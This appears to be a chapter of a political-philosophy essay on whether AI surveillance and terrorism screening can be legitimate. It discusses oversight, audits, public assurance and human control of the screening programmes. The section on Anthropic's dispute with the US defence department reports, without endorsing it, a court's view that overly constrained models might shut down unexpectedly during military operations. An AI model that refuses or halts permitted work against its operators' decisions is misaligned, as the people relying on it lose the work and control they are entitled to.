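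Locke writes that foreigners must obey a country's laws while they are in it, but that this does not make them members of its society, even if they stay all their lives. A foreign student, for example, has a duty to obey the law but cannot vote. Nagel's approach serves foreign residents better, because he thinks a state owes a justification to those who have to live under its institutions. People abroad do not live under those institutions, and a state's citizens cannot consent on their behalf, so any justification for watching them must come from self-defence and respect for their rights.

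A programme called "Catch and Revoke" put foreign residents in this position. In March 2025 the news site Axios reported that the US State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders, and would cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. This is a severe measure, since the student may face arrest and deportation. Judging whether someone "appears to support" a terrorist group is also the kind of evaluation that Robbins would not leave to machines.

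How much the AI did is unclear. At a trial in Boston that July, an immigration official testified that analysts had looked into more than 5,000 names, most of which came from Canary Mission, a website that profiles pro-Palestinian activists. In one of the best-known cases, the government revoked the visa of Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University who had co-written an opinion piece criticising the university's response to the war in Gaza. It held her for six weeks, until a federal judge ordered her release in May 2025. The public evidence does not show whether any program flagged her.

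In September 2025 the judge in the Boston case, William Young, ruled that senior officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting non-citizens for their political speech. He held that non-citizens lawfully in the country have the same freedom of speech as citizens. In January 2026 he limited the remedy to members of the academic associations that had sued.

A defender of the programme could claim that it had democratic authorisation, because Donald Trump had publicly promised to cancel the visas of "Hamas sympathizers" and had won an election. Citizens who disliked the policy knew enough to oppose it, so it meets most of what Robbins and Henschke ask for. Yet the people whose visas were at stake had no part in the election, and the constitutional right that protected some of them did not depend on anyone's vote. Better software would not have saved the policy in court either, because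 even if it had identified every critic of Israel without error, the government would still have been punishing people for lawful speech.

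## Whether the public can be assured that control exists

Citizens who agree to a secret programme in outline have to trust officials to stay within that outline when nobody outside can check. Robbins and Henschke therefore argue that a state that analyses bulk data must provide both "ensurance" and "assurance". Ensurance means safeguards that actually stop the state from misusing its power. Assurance means citizens' well-founded confidence that those safeguards exist and work.

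In their account, ensurance and assurance overlap. They hold that ensurance already fails if the state collects and uses citizens' data in secret, because people cannot withdraw their support over something they don't know about. Public knowledge is therefore one of the safeguards. It still helps to distinguish the two ideas, because a lock that stops analysts from searching a citizen's records works whether or not the citizen knows about it.

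### Four combinations

Suppose a border agency requires officials to have a reason besides the alert before placing a traveller under surveillance, and requires a second official to check that reason.

| | Citizens believe the rule works | Citizens do not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule works | Travellers are safe from baseless surveillance and know it | Travellers are safe but act as if they were not |
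| The rule does not work | Travellers are exposed and see no reason to object | Travellers are exposed and have reason to object |

If the rule works but Mara has never heard of it, she may stop writing to her father's doctors abroad or stay away from a lawful protest. The rule also lasts only as long as the people it restrains want to keep it, because nobody outside the agency would notice if a new minister dropped it.

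If there is no working rule and people know it, they suffer both the misuse and the worry, but they can at least vote against the government, go to court or encrypt their messages.

People who falsely believe that control exists do not react this way. They lack both the protection and a motive to demand it, so nothing pushes the state to correct the fault. Green's objection that token reviewers give the public a false sense of security describes this case. Eventual exposure can also damage trust in safeguards that do work. This combination may be the worst of the four because the harm has no natural end, though it is not the worst in every respect. While the false belief lasts, people speak and travel more freely than they would if they knew the truth, and the mistake might do little harm if officials rarely misused their power.

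People can also believe correctly that control exists without having been assured of it. Rosamund Powell, who studies British attitudes to the intelligence agencies, says that "James Bond-style fictions" influence how people picture them, according to Computer Weekly's *AI in national security raises proportionality and privacy concerns*. Someone who trusts an agency because of a film would trust it just as much if it had no safeguards. Well-founded confidence has to depend on the safeguards, so people would probably lose it if the safeguards disappeared.

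### Why citizens cannot see for themselves

Robbins and Henschke trace the informational deficit between the state and its citizens partly to two kinds of opacity.

Technical opacity arises when a system is too complicated for most people to follow. To judge a tap on the internet's main cables, a citizen would need to know how much traffic passes through it, which filters the agency applies, and how much data about citizens gets through "incidentally", while the agency is targeting someone else. Robbins and Henschke give the example of Ted Stevens, an American senator who had a vote on how to regulate the internet and described it as "a series of tubes".

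Algorithmic opacity is deeper, because a learned model is opaque even to the people who built it. A footnote mentions a third kind, legal opacity. American rules, for example, treat citizens and foreigners differently, and an agency might get around limits on collecting citizens' data by obtaining it from an allied country.

Each kind of opacity needs its own remedy. A government can reduce technical opacity by explaining its programmes in plain language, a job that Robbins and Henschke say governments have left to campaign groups. For learned models, they propose that the state publish a policy barring such models from deciding moral questions alone. To reduce legal opacity, the government needs to publish how it interprets its powers.

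Assuring the public does not require the state to publish everything, since Robbins and Henschke value transparency only as a means to representation. Most citizens would learn nothing from a million pages of technical logs. The state should also disclose how it selected, prepared and redacted what it releases. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether an agency published only the figures that make it look good.

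### Audits and evidence of success

Robbins and Henschke argue that bulk collection systems should be designed so that agencies can audit the data for citizens' records collected incidentally, remove them and report how many there were. If an audit found 40,000 such records one year and 4,000 the next, the public would learn that the filter had improved without learning its criteria.

Meeting this demand may itself intrude on privacy, because an auditor must first work out who is a citizen, which may mean looking closely at messages that nobody would otherwise have opened. The demand also fits badly with programmes such as passenger screening, which collects citizens' records on purpose, so an auditor would find nothing incidental in Mara's booking. A useful audit there would count how many citizens the program flagged, how many the reviewers cleared, and how long the agency kept the cleared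 citizens' data.

The other demand is for published evidence that a programme prevents terrorism, general enough not to reveal how an agency stopped a particular plot. Robbins and Henschke note that none of the examples the National Security Agency gave Congress in 2017 clearly showed that bulk data had helped prevent an attack in a liberal democracy.

An earlier episode shows why outsiders need to check such evidence. In 2013 the agency's director said that its surveillance had helped disrupt 54 terrorist plots or other activities. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose members had security clearance, then examined the phone records programme. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which those records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. The two statements are compatible, because the director's total also covered other programmes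 and "helped" can describe a very small contribution. A useful report would estimate what investigators would have missed without the programme.

### Whether surveillance deters lawful conduct

Robbins and Henschke worry about a "chilling effect", in which innocent people give up lawful activities because the state may be watching. As evidence, they say a Pew Research Center poll found that a quarter of Americans had changed their behaviour because of government surveillance.

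The poll does not quite support this. *Americans' Privacy Strategies Post-Snowden* (Shelton, Rainie and Madden, 2015) surveyed 475 adults from a representative online panel in the winter of 2014–15. Of the 87% who had heard of the surveillance programmes, a quarter said they had changed how they used email, search engines, social media or phones "a great deal" or "somewhat". That is 22% of all adults rather than a quarter, though the difference is smaller than the survey's margin of error of 5.6 percentage points.

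A bigger problem is that people can change how they use email without giving up anything valuable. Answers to other questions come closer to measuring a chilling effect. Among people aware of the programmes, 13% had avoided certain terms online and 14% spoke more in person instead of communicating online or by phone. Even these answers do not show how many people dropped a political activity, and people may misremember or exaggerate what they changed.

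The poll also gives some reason to doubt that more information would reduce the effect. Among people who had heard "a lot" about the surveillance, 38% had changed their habits. Perhaps learning about it made them cautious, or perhaps cautious people follow such news more closely. Robbins and Henschke could fairly reply that hearing about surveillance is different from hearing about its safeguards.

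Stronger evidence comes from studies of what people did. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell abruptly after the Snowden revelations of June 2013. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker used Google data from many countries and found that people also searched less for terms that might get them into trouble with the American government. Nearly all of this reading and searching would have been lawful. The effect is hard to separate from changes in the news, since interest in terrorism had risen after the Boston Marathon bombing that April, but both studies compared sensitive topics with less sensitive ones. Together they make it likely that learning about surveillance deterred some people, but they cannot show whether learning about safeguards would undo that effect.

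### What people say they accept

The most relevant research on public attitudes comes from the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS). *UK Public Attitudes to National Security Data Processing* (Powell, Oswald and Janjeva, 2025) combined a survey with a citizens' panel of 33 people. The polling firm Savanta surveyed 3,035 adults online in October and November 2024, with a separate sample of 519 people aged 18 to 24 (*Perceptions of Automated Data Sharing for National Security*, 2025).

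Powell and colleagues found strong overall support for national security agencies' use of data. More people supported this than opposed it, even for identifiable medical records. Support was lower among young and vulnerable adults. People were more willing to let agencies analyse public posts than private messages, and they opposed sharing personal data with political parties or companies.

Respondents did not regard automated processing as inherently less intrusive than processing by a person, which weakens the common defence of bulk analysis that no human reads most of the data. They cared as much about accuracy and fairness as about privacy, so a program that wrongly flags someone would trouble them even if it never exposed that person's messages to anyone.

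Robust oversight was a top priority in every context, yet people knew little about Britain's existing oversight. According to Computer Weekly, 61% said they understood the agencies' work only slightly or not at all, and 7% said they understood it a lot. Their support is therefore based mostly on trust, and the survey cannot show whether that trust is well founded. Powell and colleagues expect that better awareness of the oversight system would increase trust significantly. It might, but people became more concerned when they learned about particular activities, such as the collection of facial recognition data.

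Other surveys have similar findings on oversight. After consulting more than 10,000 people about police use of AI, the British research centre CENTRIC (2025) reported a need for independent oversight of every deployment. In a US poll by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, 76% of respondents were concerned that AI could enable unprecedented surveillance of citizens (Rocco).

People's answers depend heavily on whom they imagine being monitored. In the Pew survey, 57% called it unacceptable for their government to monitor American citizens' communications, but 65% supported monitoring people who search online for words such as "explosives". The doctoral student who studies terrorism would be both a citizen and someone who searches for such words.

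### What disclosure would tell a terrorist

Governments object that anything they tell the public they also tell terrorists. That is a good reason to keep selection criteria secret, such as a scenario that flags late bookings, but a weak reason to withhold most facts about how officials treat the people a program flags.

In the border example, an agency could announce that its program issued 10,090 alerts in a year and that reviewers cleared 9,518 of them. A terrorist would learn that the program flags about one traveller in a thousand, which does not help him avoid it. Publishing weekly alert counts for each small airport could be dangerous, because a group that had sent one member through might find out whether the program had flagged him. Publishing annual national totals would avoid this.

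Secrecy is easiest to justify for recall, the share of real suspects that a system identifies, because publishing that a system misses most of them could encourage an attacker. But Robbins and Henschke demand that citizens have evidence of effectiveness, which includes recall. The obvious way to resolve this conflict is to let someone trustworthy see the evidence and publish a verdict.

Secrecy also protects officials from embarrassment. No terrorist could have used the clerical mistake that the government kept from Rahinah Ibrahim for years.

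### When to trust someone else's inspection

Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation is a good example of such a proxy. The reviewer is an outside lawyer with high-level security clearance who can see secret material, question officials and write reports that the government must lay before Parliament. The reviewer can recommend changes but cannot order them.

In 2016 David Anderson, then the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, led a review of the British agencies' bulk powers. His team examined about 60 case studies from the agencies, along with internal documents. He found a proven operational case for three of the four powers, and a distinct but still unproven one for the fourth, which allows agencies to hack many devices at once. The public could not have reached this verdict alone, and his refusal to call the fourth case proven suggests he was not simply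 repeating what the agencies told him. But the agencies supplied the case studies, and successes reveal little about how many innocent people a power affects. He was also asked to judge only whether the powers were useful, not whether they were proportionate.

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's office has more direct power, because its judges must approve the most intrusive warrants and its inspectors check how agencies use them. Sir Brian Leveson, the commissioner when the CETaS study appeared, warned that AI could let investigations cover far more people. A judge who approves a warrant for one search may then be approving intrusion into the privacy of all of them.

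Secret courts have a worse record as a source of assurance. The American foreign intelligence court, which Robbins and Henschke mention as a stand-in for citizens, each year approves the rules for limiting data about Americans. From 2006 its judges repeatedly authorised the bulk collection of phone records, usually after hearing only the government. In 2015 an appeals court that had heard both sides in public ruled against the programme, so citizens who had relied on the secret court's approval would have been mistaken.

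Parliamentary committees have the advantage that voters can remove their members, but governments may control what the committees publish. The British Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee sent the prime minister its report on Russia in October 2019, and the public did not see it until July 2020, after a general election. Aggregate statistics don't require the public to rely on anyone's judgement, but this helps only if they include the relevant information. Germany's passenger figures, for instance, leave out how many pattern alerts officials confirmed.

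Citizens have good reason to trust any of these proxies if it would probably have discovered a failure and told the public. Suppose citizens think a programme has a 30% chance of containing a serious hidden fault. If a reviewer would find and report 80% of such faults, and never reports one that doesn't exist, a clean report should lower their estimate to about 8%. If she would report only 10% of them, because the agency chooses her files or edits her conclusions, a clean report should lower it only to about 28%.

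Citizens cannot measure these rates directly, but they can check whether a proxy picks its own cases, has technical staff, does not depend for its job or budget on the people it inspects, and can say publicly that an agency has refused it access. A good proxy should also sometimes publish unfavourable findings, as the Canadian review agency did when it criticised the border scenarios and the no-fly list. Those findings gave Canadians more reason to trust the reviewer, even though they reduced the grounds for trusting the programmes.

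### Limits set by a supplier

A company that sells software to the state can also limit how the state uses it. Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, did this in its contracts with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) writes that his company was the first leading AI developer to put models on the government's classified networks, and that officials used them for intelligence analysis among other work. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

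In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to require its AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and the company refused on 26 February. It said the department's latest wording had made "virtually no progress" on preventing mass surveillance of Americans, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). President Trump ordered the federal government to stop working with the company, and in March Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk under two laws.

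The courts have disagreed over this. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety, and blocked Trump's government-wide ban. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority accepted that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. It held that the company's motives were irrelevant under the second law, and that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term rather than for its opinions.

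Judge Henderson dissented. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), she argued that the law concerned subversive and deceptive acts and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its own restrictions. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, argued on 20 November that the full court would probably grant it. The exclusion from the department's supply chain stands for now.

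The government's democratic argument is that voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. Amodei himself conceded that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions" (quoted in Reason, 2026). Many Americans nevertheless supported Anthropic's right to set limits. In a poll of 1,976 adults on 25 February, 47% thought that penalising the company would be government overreach and 29% thought it necessary for national security (ITIF, *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits*, 2026).

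A promise to use a tool only lawfully does little to assure citizens if the government's interpretation of the law is secret, as it was for the phone records programme. An explicit ban on mass surveillance is easier to understand, though "mass" also needs a definition. The department may have refused the ban because it objected on principle to giving a supplier a veto, so its refusal does not prove that it planned mass surveillance.

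The ban was a narrow safeguard because it covered Americans and did not protect foreigners like those whose phones SKYNET scored. The government could also turn to another supplier with looser terms. Henderson warned that any replacement would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation.

A supplier is also poorly placed to tell the public that the state has broken a limit. Anthropic said it had no "back door" or remote off switch, and a company may see little of what happens on a classified network. The department said it distrusted Anthropic partly because an executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, but other suppliers now have a commercial reason not to ask how officials use their products.

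## Whether legitimacy depends on human control

Audits, inspectors and published figures can help citizens find out whether anyone controls a screening system. Legitimacy depends on the answer only if a state needs such control in order to have the right to use the system. An argument that it does, drawing on Robbins and on theories of democratic legitimacy, has four premises:

1. A state may exercise serious power over people only if it has reasons they could accept and someone answers for the decision.
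2. Naming a person as a terrorism suspect, and acting on it, is an exercise of that power.
3. An opaque system can neither give such reasons nor answer for its output.
4. Only people with meaningful control over the output can do both.

If all this is true, a state acts illegitimately when it acts on such a system's output without meaningful human control. This conclusion is about the use of the system, so the state could still have the right to tax Mara even if it has no right to ground her this way.

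Stone and Mittelstadt define power as the ability to make decisions that affect other people's interests without their agreement. Secret surveillance counts as power on this definition, even though it does not force Mara to do anything. An alert that an officer closes after twenty minutes hardly affects her. The argument therefore applies much more to surveillance, watchlists, flight bans and detention than to alerts.

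Most accounts of meaningful control require at least that someone knows enough, has the time and power to change the result, and can be held accountable for it. Here the term has to mean only this minimum. Robbins's conditions also require the public to help legitimise the tasks a state gives to AI. If control included that, a state without public support would lack control by definition, and the claim that legitimacy depends on control would be partly circular.

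### Why a person should answer for the decision

Answering for a decision involves explaining it to those entitled to ask, facing criticism and bearing the consequences if it was wrong. Engineers can retrain a program or switch it off, but it cannot lose a job and owes the traveller no duty. Wood goes further and holds that current systems do not make decisions. They execute processes, and people decide to use them. If he is right, there is always a human decision involved, and the problem is ensuring that whoever made it has to answer for it.

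Engin and colleagues treat accountability as part of governing itself. They propose a "non-delegable core" of decisions for which a human must remain answerable, however capable algorithms become. Better models would not weaken this position, because it concerns who answers for a decision rather than the quality of the output. It also explains why Mara should care who decides. An officer who may have to defend a flight ban before a judge is subject to the law, as she is, but if nobody has to defend the ban, the law does not restrain the power she is subject to.

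Mara also needs reasons that she can respond to. If officials tell her what they suspect about her trip, she can respond with a letter from her father's hospital, but the letter can't help her if they say only that a program flagged her.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) cites research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people more readily accept even unfavourable decisions if the authorities explain them in a way that shows neutrality and respect. This is evidence about legitimacy only in the descriptive sense, since a polite letter might also persuade Mara to accept a ban that she should contest.

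Another defence of human control starts from the idea that legitimacy is a relation between people. The philosopher David Estlund objects to rule by experts because being right does not give someone the right to be in charge, and the same applies to an accurate program. However, Stone and Mittelstadt count those who design, buy and use a system among its decision-makers. When a state lets a program issue flight bans, people are still exercising power over travellers. Their right to that power needs to be justified, but it does not follow that one of them must approve each ban.

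### Whether the public can see which law applies

In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that people must be able to see that the state treats them as equals, because everyone is fallible and tends to misjudge other people's interests. This principle of publicity does not require the state to disclose everything, but people who make a reasonable effort must be able to check how it treats them. Christiano also argues that officials have authority mainly because they carry out what a democratic assembly has decided.

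A learned model can lead officials to depart from what parliament decided without anyone noticing. Suppose parliament allows flight bans for people who threaten aircraft, and developers train a model on earlier bans. If officials also used to ban some protesters, the model may continue the practice. Someone who sees only a score cannot tell whether it reflects the statute or the officials' old habit. Abiri therefore holds that a decision fails a basic test of democratic legitimacy if the authorities cannot explain how it follows from the facts and rules in a way that the affected person can understand.

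The philosopher Seth Lazar similarly argues that people must be able to know about and challenge any power that governs them. MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy* summarises his worry that opaque systems could make this impossible.

Publicity is a good reason to keep opaque models out of serious decisions, but a weaker reason to require a human decision-maker. If Canada published Mara's scenario and a computer applied it automatically, anyone could check which rule had flagged her. But she would have no one who could consider her circumstances and answer for the result.

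John Danaher argues in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that "algocracy", or government by algorithm, threatens legitimacy. In his view, legitimate public decision-making must allow people to take part in it and understand it, and reliance on algorithms limits both. He is pessimistic about the remedies because resisting algorithms could mean giving up better decisions, while accommodating them, for example through human review or technology that enhances people's understanding, may not restore real participation.

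Citizens help make the law on flight bans, but they have no part in the decision about Mara, whether an ordinary officer or a system makes it. Danaher's argument is therefore most convincing when a system settles a policy question, such as how many innocent travellers to stop for each suspect.

### If the machine makes fewer mistakes

Keeping a person in charge could lead to more deaths if that person makes more mistakes than the machine. *The Ghost in the Machine*, an article on counter-terrorism and AI, argues that fears of machines outside human control must be weighed against the ability to reduce the number of victims. Officials acting on their own judgement may also restrict people's liberty by stopping innocent travellers from flying when a program would have left them alone.

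A human veto spares fewer innocent people for each suspect missed when the program flags fewer innocent people to begin with. In the border example, the careful reviewer spared about 528 innocent travellers for every suspect she let go. Suppose a better program flags the same 90 suspects but only 100 innocent people instead of 10,000. A reviewer who works equally well still lets 18 suspects go but spares only 95 innocent people, or about five per suspect. Sparing five people may not be worth missing one suspect if they would have faced only a short interview at the airport, but many people would think it worthwhile if they would have faced months in detention.

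Joseph Raz's theory of authority gives the objection a philosophical basis. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz argues that one person normally has authority over another if following that person's directives would help the other act on the reasons that already apply to them better than relying on their own judgement would. A patient has good reason to follow a doctor's instructions about a dose, because overruling the doctor whenever they disagree would lose the benefit of the doctor's knowledge. By analogy, an officer who wants to stop only dangerous people should defer to a program that identifies them better than she can.

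The analogy fails when the officer has information that the program lacks. A patient who remembers an allergy should mention it, however good the doctor is, and an officer who has read the hospital's letter about Mara's father should not defer to a program that was not given it. The officer's reason to trust the program also does not give Mara a reason to accept the ban, since she already knows that she is no danger to the plane. Raz also excludes matters on which it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. A democracy might reasonably count the question of whom it treats as an enemy among these matters.

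McKendrick shows that one can argue for prediction and still require human decisions. She says one advantage of automation is that a state can measure a program's false positives and compare them with those of other methods. She would keep people out of the early analysis, because a machine can discard most citizens' data before anyone reads it. But she insists on an informed human decision before the state intervenes based on a prediction, because a model's output is only a cue for human attention, not proof.

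One of her examples suggests that human attention can prevent deaths as well as cause them. Before the murder of the British soldier Lee Rigby in 2013, a social media platform that used AI to help find terrorist accounts closed 11 accounts linked to one of the killers. One contained an exchange that a parliamentary committee described as the single piece of evidence that could have prevented the attack, but the platform did not pass it on.

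If a program would save many more lives without a human veto, a state might be justified in using it that way even if doing so were illegitimate. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that apartheid South Africa was an illegitimate regime but could still permissibly enforce the law against murder. An emergency might similarly justify acting on a program that humans don't control, although the state would still owe something to the people it harmed. Engin and colleagues add that a state fails the public if it refuses a system that would materially improve people's lives. The accuracy objection can therefore show that other considerations sometimes matter more than legitimacy, but the state cannot use a low error rate to explain to the traveller who was entitled to ban her and why.

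### Human analysts are opaque too

Officials may not know their own reasons. In a 1977 study by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. When asked why, they did not mention its position. An officer who says she stopped Mara because of a late booking may likewise have been reacting to Mara's accent without realising it.

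Programs are in some ways easier to examine than officers. Testers can change only the region a traveller has visited, see whether the score changes, and repeat this on a million records. An officer given the same test would get tired, remember earlier cases and notice that she was being tested. An agency that wants to know whether it treats people from one region more harshly may learn more from testing a model than from interviewing its staff.

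However, the state owes Mara a justification for the ban, which is different from an accurate account of the officer's thinking. If the officer cites her late booking, other people can check when she bought the ticket, whether a late purchase is a good enough reason for a ban, and whether the officer lets other late bookers fly. If the reason is inadequate, a judge can lift the ban without finding out what really motivated the officer.

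This reply weakens the claim that only people can give reasons. A language model could also write a justification, answer Mara's questions about it and change its assessment when she sent the hospital's letter. Others could check its claims as they check the officer's. But the model would not hold an office and could not be disciplined for inventing a reason, so an official would have to defend the justification as her own. Human analysts therefore differ from machines more in accountability than in transparency.

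### Who takes the blame

Requiring a person to answer for the machine may only provide someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, argues that a human operator with limited control often takes the blame when an automated system fails. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because they protect the technology by absorbing the blame, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators did not realise that a valve was stuck open, partly because a light on their control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

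Border agencies could easily put their reviewers in this position. An officer with 500 files to review in an eight-hour shift has about 58 seconds for each. If she clears an attacker, the file will show her name, but not the names of the manager who set her workload or the official who chose the threshold that produced so many alerts.

Defenders of human control can fairly say that this officer never had meaningful control, so her case is an example of what they oppose. But when an agency must show that it has human control, a hurried reviewer costs less to employ than a good one. Unless the rules also cover workload, information and the power to refuse, they may create more crumple zones, where people are blamed for decisions they had little control over.

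Having to answer for a decision is different from deserving punishment for it, so an inquiry should ask what each person could have changed. The officer had less than a minute to notice something that might have changed one result, while her manager could have given her more time for all 500.

### When an institution has control

Control may be spread across an organisation. In a hypothetical agency, the engineers know the model's weaknesses, the lawyers know the limits of the agency's powers, and a separate office can lift a ban. No single employee understands the whole system, but the agency tests the model every month, raises the threshold when there are too many false alerts, and corrects mistakes within a day. This agency might fail Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, which requires at least one person to understand both the system and their responsibility for it. Yet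 it seems to have better control than an agency with one expert who understands the system but has no power to change it.

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can even hold a position that most of its members reject. Suppose that the law allows a flight ban only if a person both intends an attack and has the means to carry one out, and three officials consider a traveller:

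| Official | Does she intend an attack? | Does she have the means? | Should she be banned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the officials vote directly on the ban, the traveller may fly. If they vote on each condition and apply the law to the results, they ban her, although Ben and Carla both think the law forbids the ban. The agency can state a clear reason for the second result, which supports the view that institutions can have reasons of their own. But the traveller is then under a ban that only one of the three officials would personally defend. The agency needs a rule about who must defend the ban, just as a government minister must defend a cabinet decision after arguing against it in private.

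For much of the work, institutional control is the only kind available. McKendrick notes that people do not have time to back up a machine that searches perhaps millions of examples for a pattern of behaviour. Managers can still decide what the machine looks for, test it, limit what follows from a match and withdraw the machine from use. Wood argues that people can control a system through limits set in advance. This suits organisations well, because they can keep enforcing a limit after the person who set it has left.

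But managers see totals, and they can't learn anything about Mara's father from a monthly error rate of 0.1%. An agency that controls its program well could still refuse to listen to her. The premise that only people can supply reasons and answers therefore needs to allow that institutions can supply them too. When the measure is serious, a named official must also be required to defend the decision, and someone must be able to change it in the individual case.

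### Whether human approval makes a bad policy respectable

Researchers in critical terrorism studies examine how governments and experts define terrorism, and which policies those definitions help to justify. Martini (2025), in *Developing CTS 4-o*, argues that describing AI as "infallible" helps to legitimise counter-terrorism measures and obscures the people and companies behind the technology. She adds that debates about futuristic uses of AI distract from what governments already do.

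Human approval might seem to correct this, because it makes a responsible person visible again. It could also create the false sense of security that Green warns about, leading citizens to stop asking whether the state should rate people as potential terrorists at all.

Privacy International has told the UN that an AI assessment alone should not be a basis for reasonable suspicion, because its predictions are only probable. But a witness's identification of a suspect is also only probably right, and the police may act on it. A better reason is that a person flagged by an alert like Mara's is still very unlikely to be involved in terrorism, and nobody can question the program as they could question a witness.

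Privacy International is more persuasive when it says that governments should consider the combined effect of their surveillance measures before adding another. An officer reviewing Mara's file can decide whether the evidence justifies a search, but not whether the country already has too many cameras and databases, so her approval, however careful, does not settle whether the programme should exist.

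Having an officer approve each search would not by itself restrict a surveillance system to the purpose that justified it. The New York police department's Domain Awareness System combines 3,000 cameras and number-plate readers with other sensors. The police installed it to counter terrorism, but McKendrick reports very few examples of its use for that purpose.

These criticisms do not refute the argument for human control, because the argument is that control is necessary for legitimacy, not that it is sufficient. A law that treats atheists as terrorists is no better when an official enforces it personally and carefully.

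### Two states with the same error rate

Two hypothetical countries, Northland and Southland, each screen 10 million travellers a year. After all corrections, each has wrongly banned 50 people from flying and missed 10 real suspects. Officials decide every case in Northland, while in Southland a program issues the bans and nobody reviews them. Someone who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer either country.

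Suppose that Mara is one of the 50 in both. In Northland, an official read her letter from the hospital, wrongly decided that it was forged, and told her so. In Southland, nobody read it. She cannot fly in either case, but Northland has treated her better. Someone considered what she had to say, and that person will have to explain the mistake if it is ever discovered. This suggests that human control has some value beyond reducing errors.

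The comparison changes if Northland's officials work under a secret decree, give no reasons and never face a court, while Southland's parliament adopted its program after a public debate, the state publishes the program's error rates, and a judge can cancel any ban. Southland then seems to have the better claim to legitimacy, even though a machine makes the initial decision, because a human decision-maker who answers to nobody adds very little legitimacy.

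People still have some control over the program in this second version of Southland, however. Parliament decides whether it runs, and the judge can change the result in an individual case. Removing human control altogether would mean removing both powers, and few people would then think that Southland's openness about error rates was enough. The example weakens the claim that a person must approve every ban beforehand, but it does not show that a state can do without people who have real power over the result.

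### A nearly perfect classifier

Suppose instead that a program flags 99 of the 100 real suspects and only one of the almost 10 million innocent travellers. Nobody, not even its developers, knows what it responds to. If the careful reviewer keeps only 80% of the real suspects it flags, she will let about 20 go to protect at most one innocent person. Her veto is hard to defend on grounds of accuracy.

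The classifier's evidence is better than the evidence in a similar puzzle from the philosophy of law. A hundred prisoners are in a yard, and 99 of them attack a guard. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, but most people think that a court should not convict any of them on that basis alone. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012) suggest that this is because the evidence against any particular prisoner would have been the same whether or not he had taken part. By contrast, if a flagged suspect had been innocent, the classifier would almost certainly not have flagged him.

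The state would therefore have a strong and easily explained reason to believe that a flagged person was a suspect, because the program is right about 99 of every 100 people it flags. An innocent traveller who was flagged could understand that reason but would have no way to answer it, because she would know that the program was wrong about her but not which fact it had misread.

When nobody can explain an individual decision, Abiri suggests that the authorities could instead publish what the system is for and what it will not do, send people short letters in plain language, and guarantee a review of the decision. These measures would help the innocent traveller only if the reviewer could consider something other than the score.

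Such a good program would also reduce the need for unexplained measures. If 99 of every 100 flagged people were involved in terrorism, investigators who followed up the alerts would often find messages, payments or contacts that they could show to a judge as reasons for acting. The case is harder when a flagged person is about to board a plane and there is little time to investigate. Officials could defend holding that person for a few hours, much as they would evacuate a building when a reliable fire alarm goes off. They could not defend a permanent ban in the same way, because they would have had time to look for evidence.

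No agency could currently show that it had a program this good, because there are too few confirmed terrorists to test how many it would miss. Even if an agency could show this, people might still reject the program. Abiri suggests that a perfectly benevolent AI could still face a crisis of legitimacy, because good performance does not guarantee that people recognise a system's right to govern them.

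### Necessary, helpful or only a sign

Human control is plausibly necessary for legitimacy when a state takes serious measures against a particular person, so that no amount of accuracy, openness or public support can make up for its absence. Someone must be able to change the result, either beforehand or soon enough afterwards to matter, and someone must be answerable for it. Even an almost perfect classifier would not remove this need, because a person it misclassified would otherwise have no recourse. Legitimacy does not require an official to approve every output, however. A state can legitimately let a machine sort records or issue an alert that leads only to a brief check.

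Stone and Mittelstadt separate the question of who may hold power from questions about how the holder should use it and for what ends. This distinction is a reason for caution about calling human control "necessary" for legitimacy. Human control is mainly a requirement on how a state uses its power. Meeting such a requirement does not entitle anyone to the power, but breaking it can take an entitlement away. If parliament allows flight bans on condition that an official decides each case, an agency that leaves the decision to a program exceeds its authority. Human control is necessary in that country because the law requires it, but another country's parliament might choose a different safeguard.

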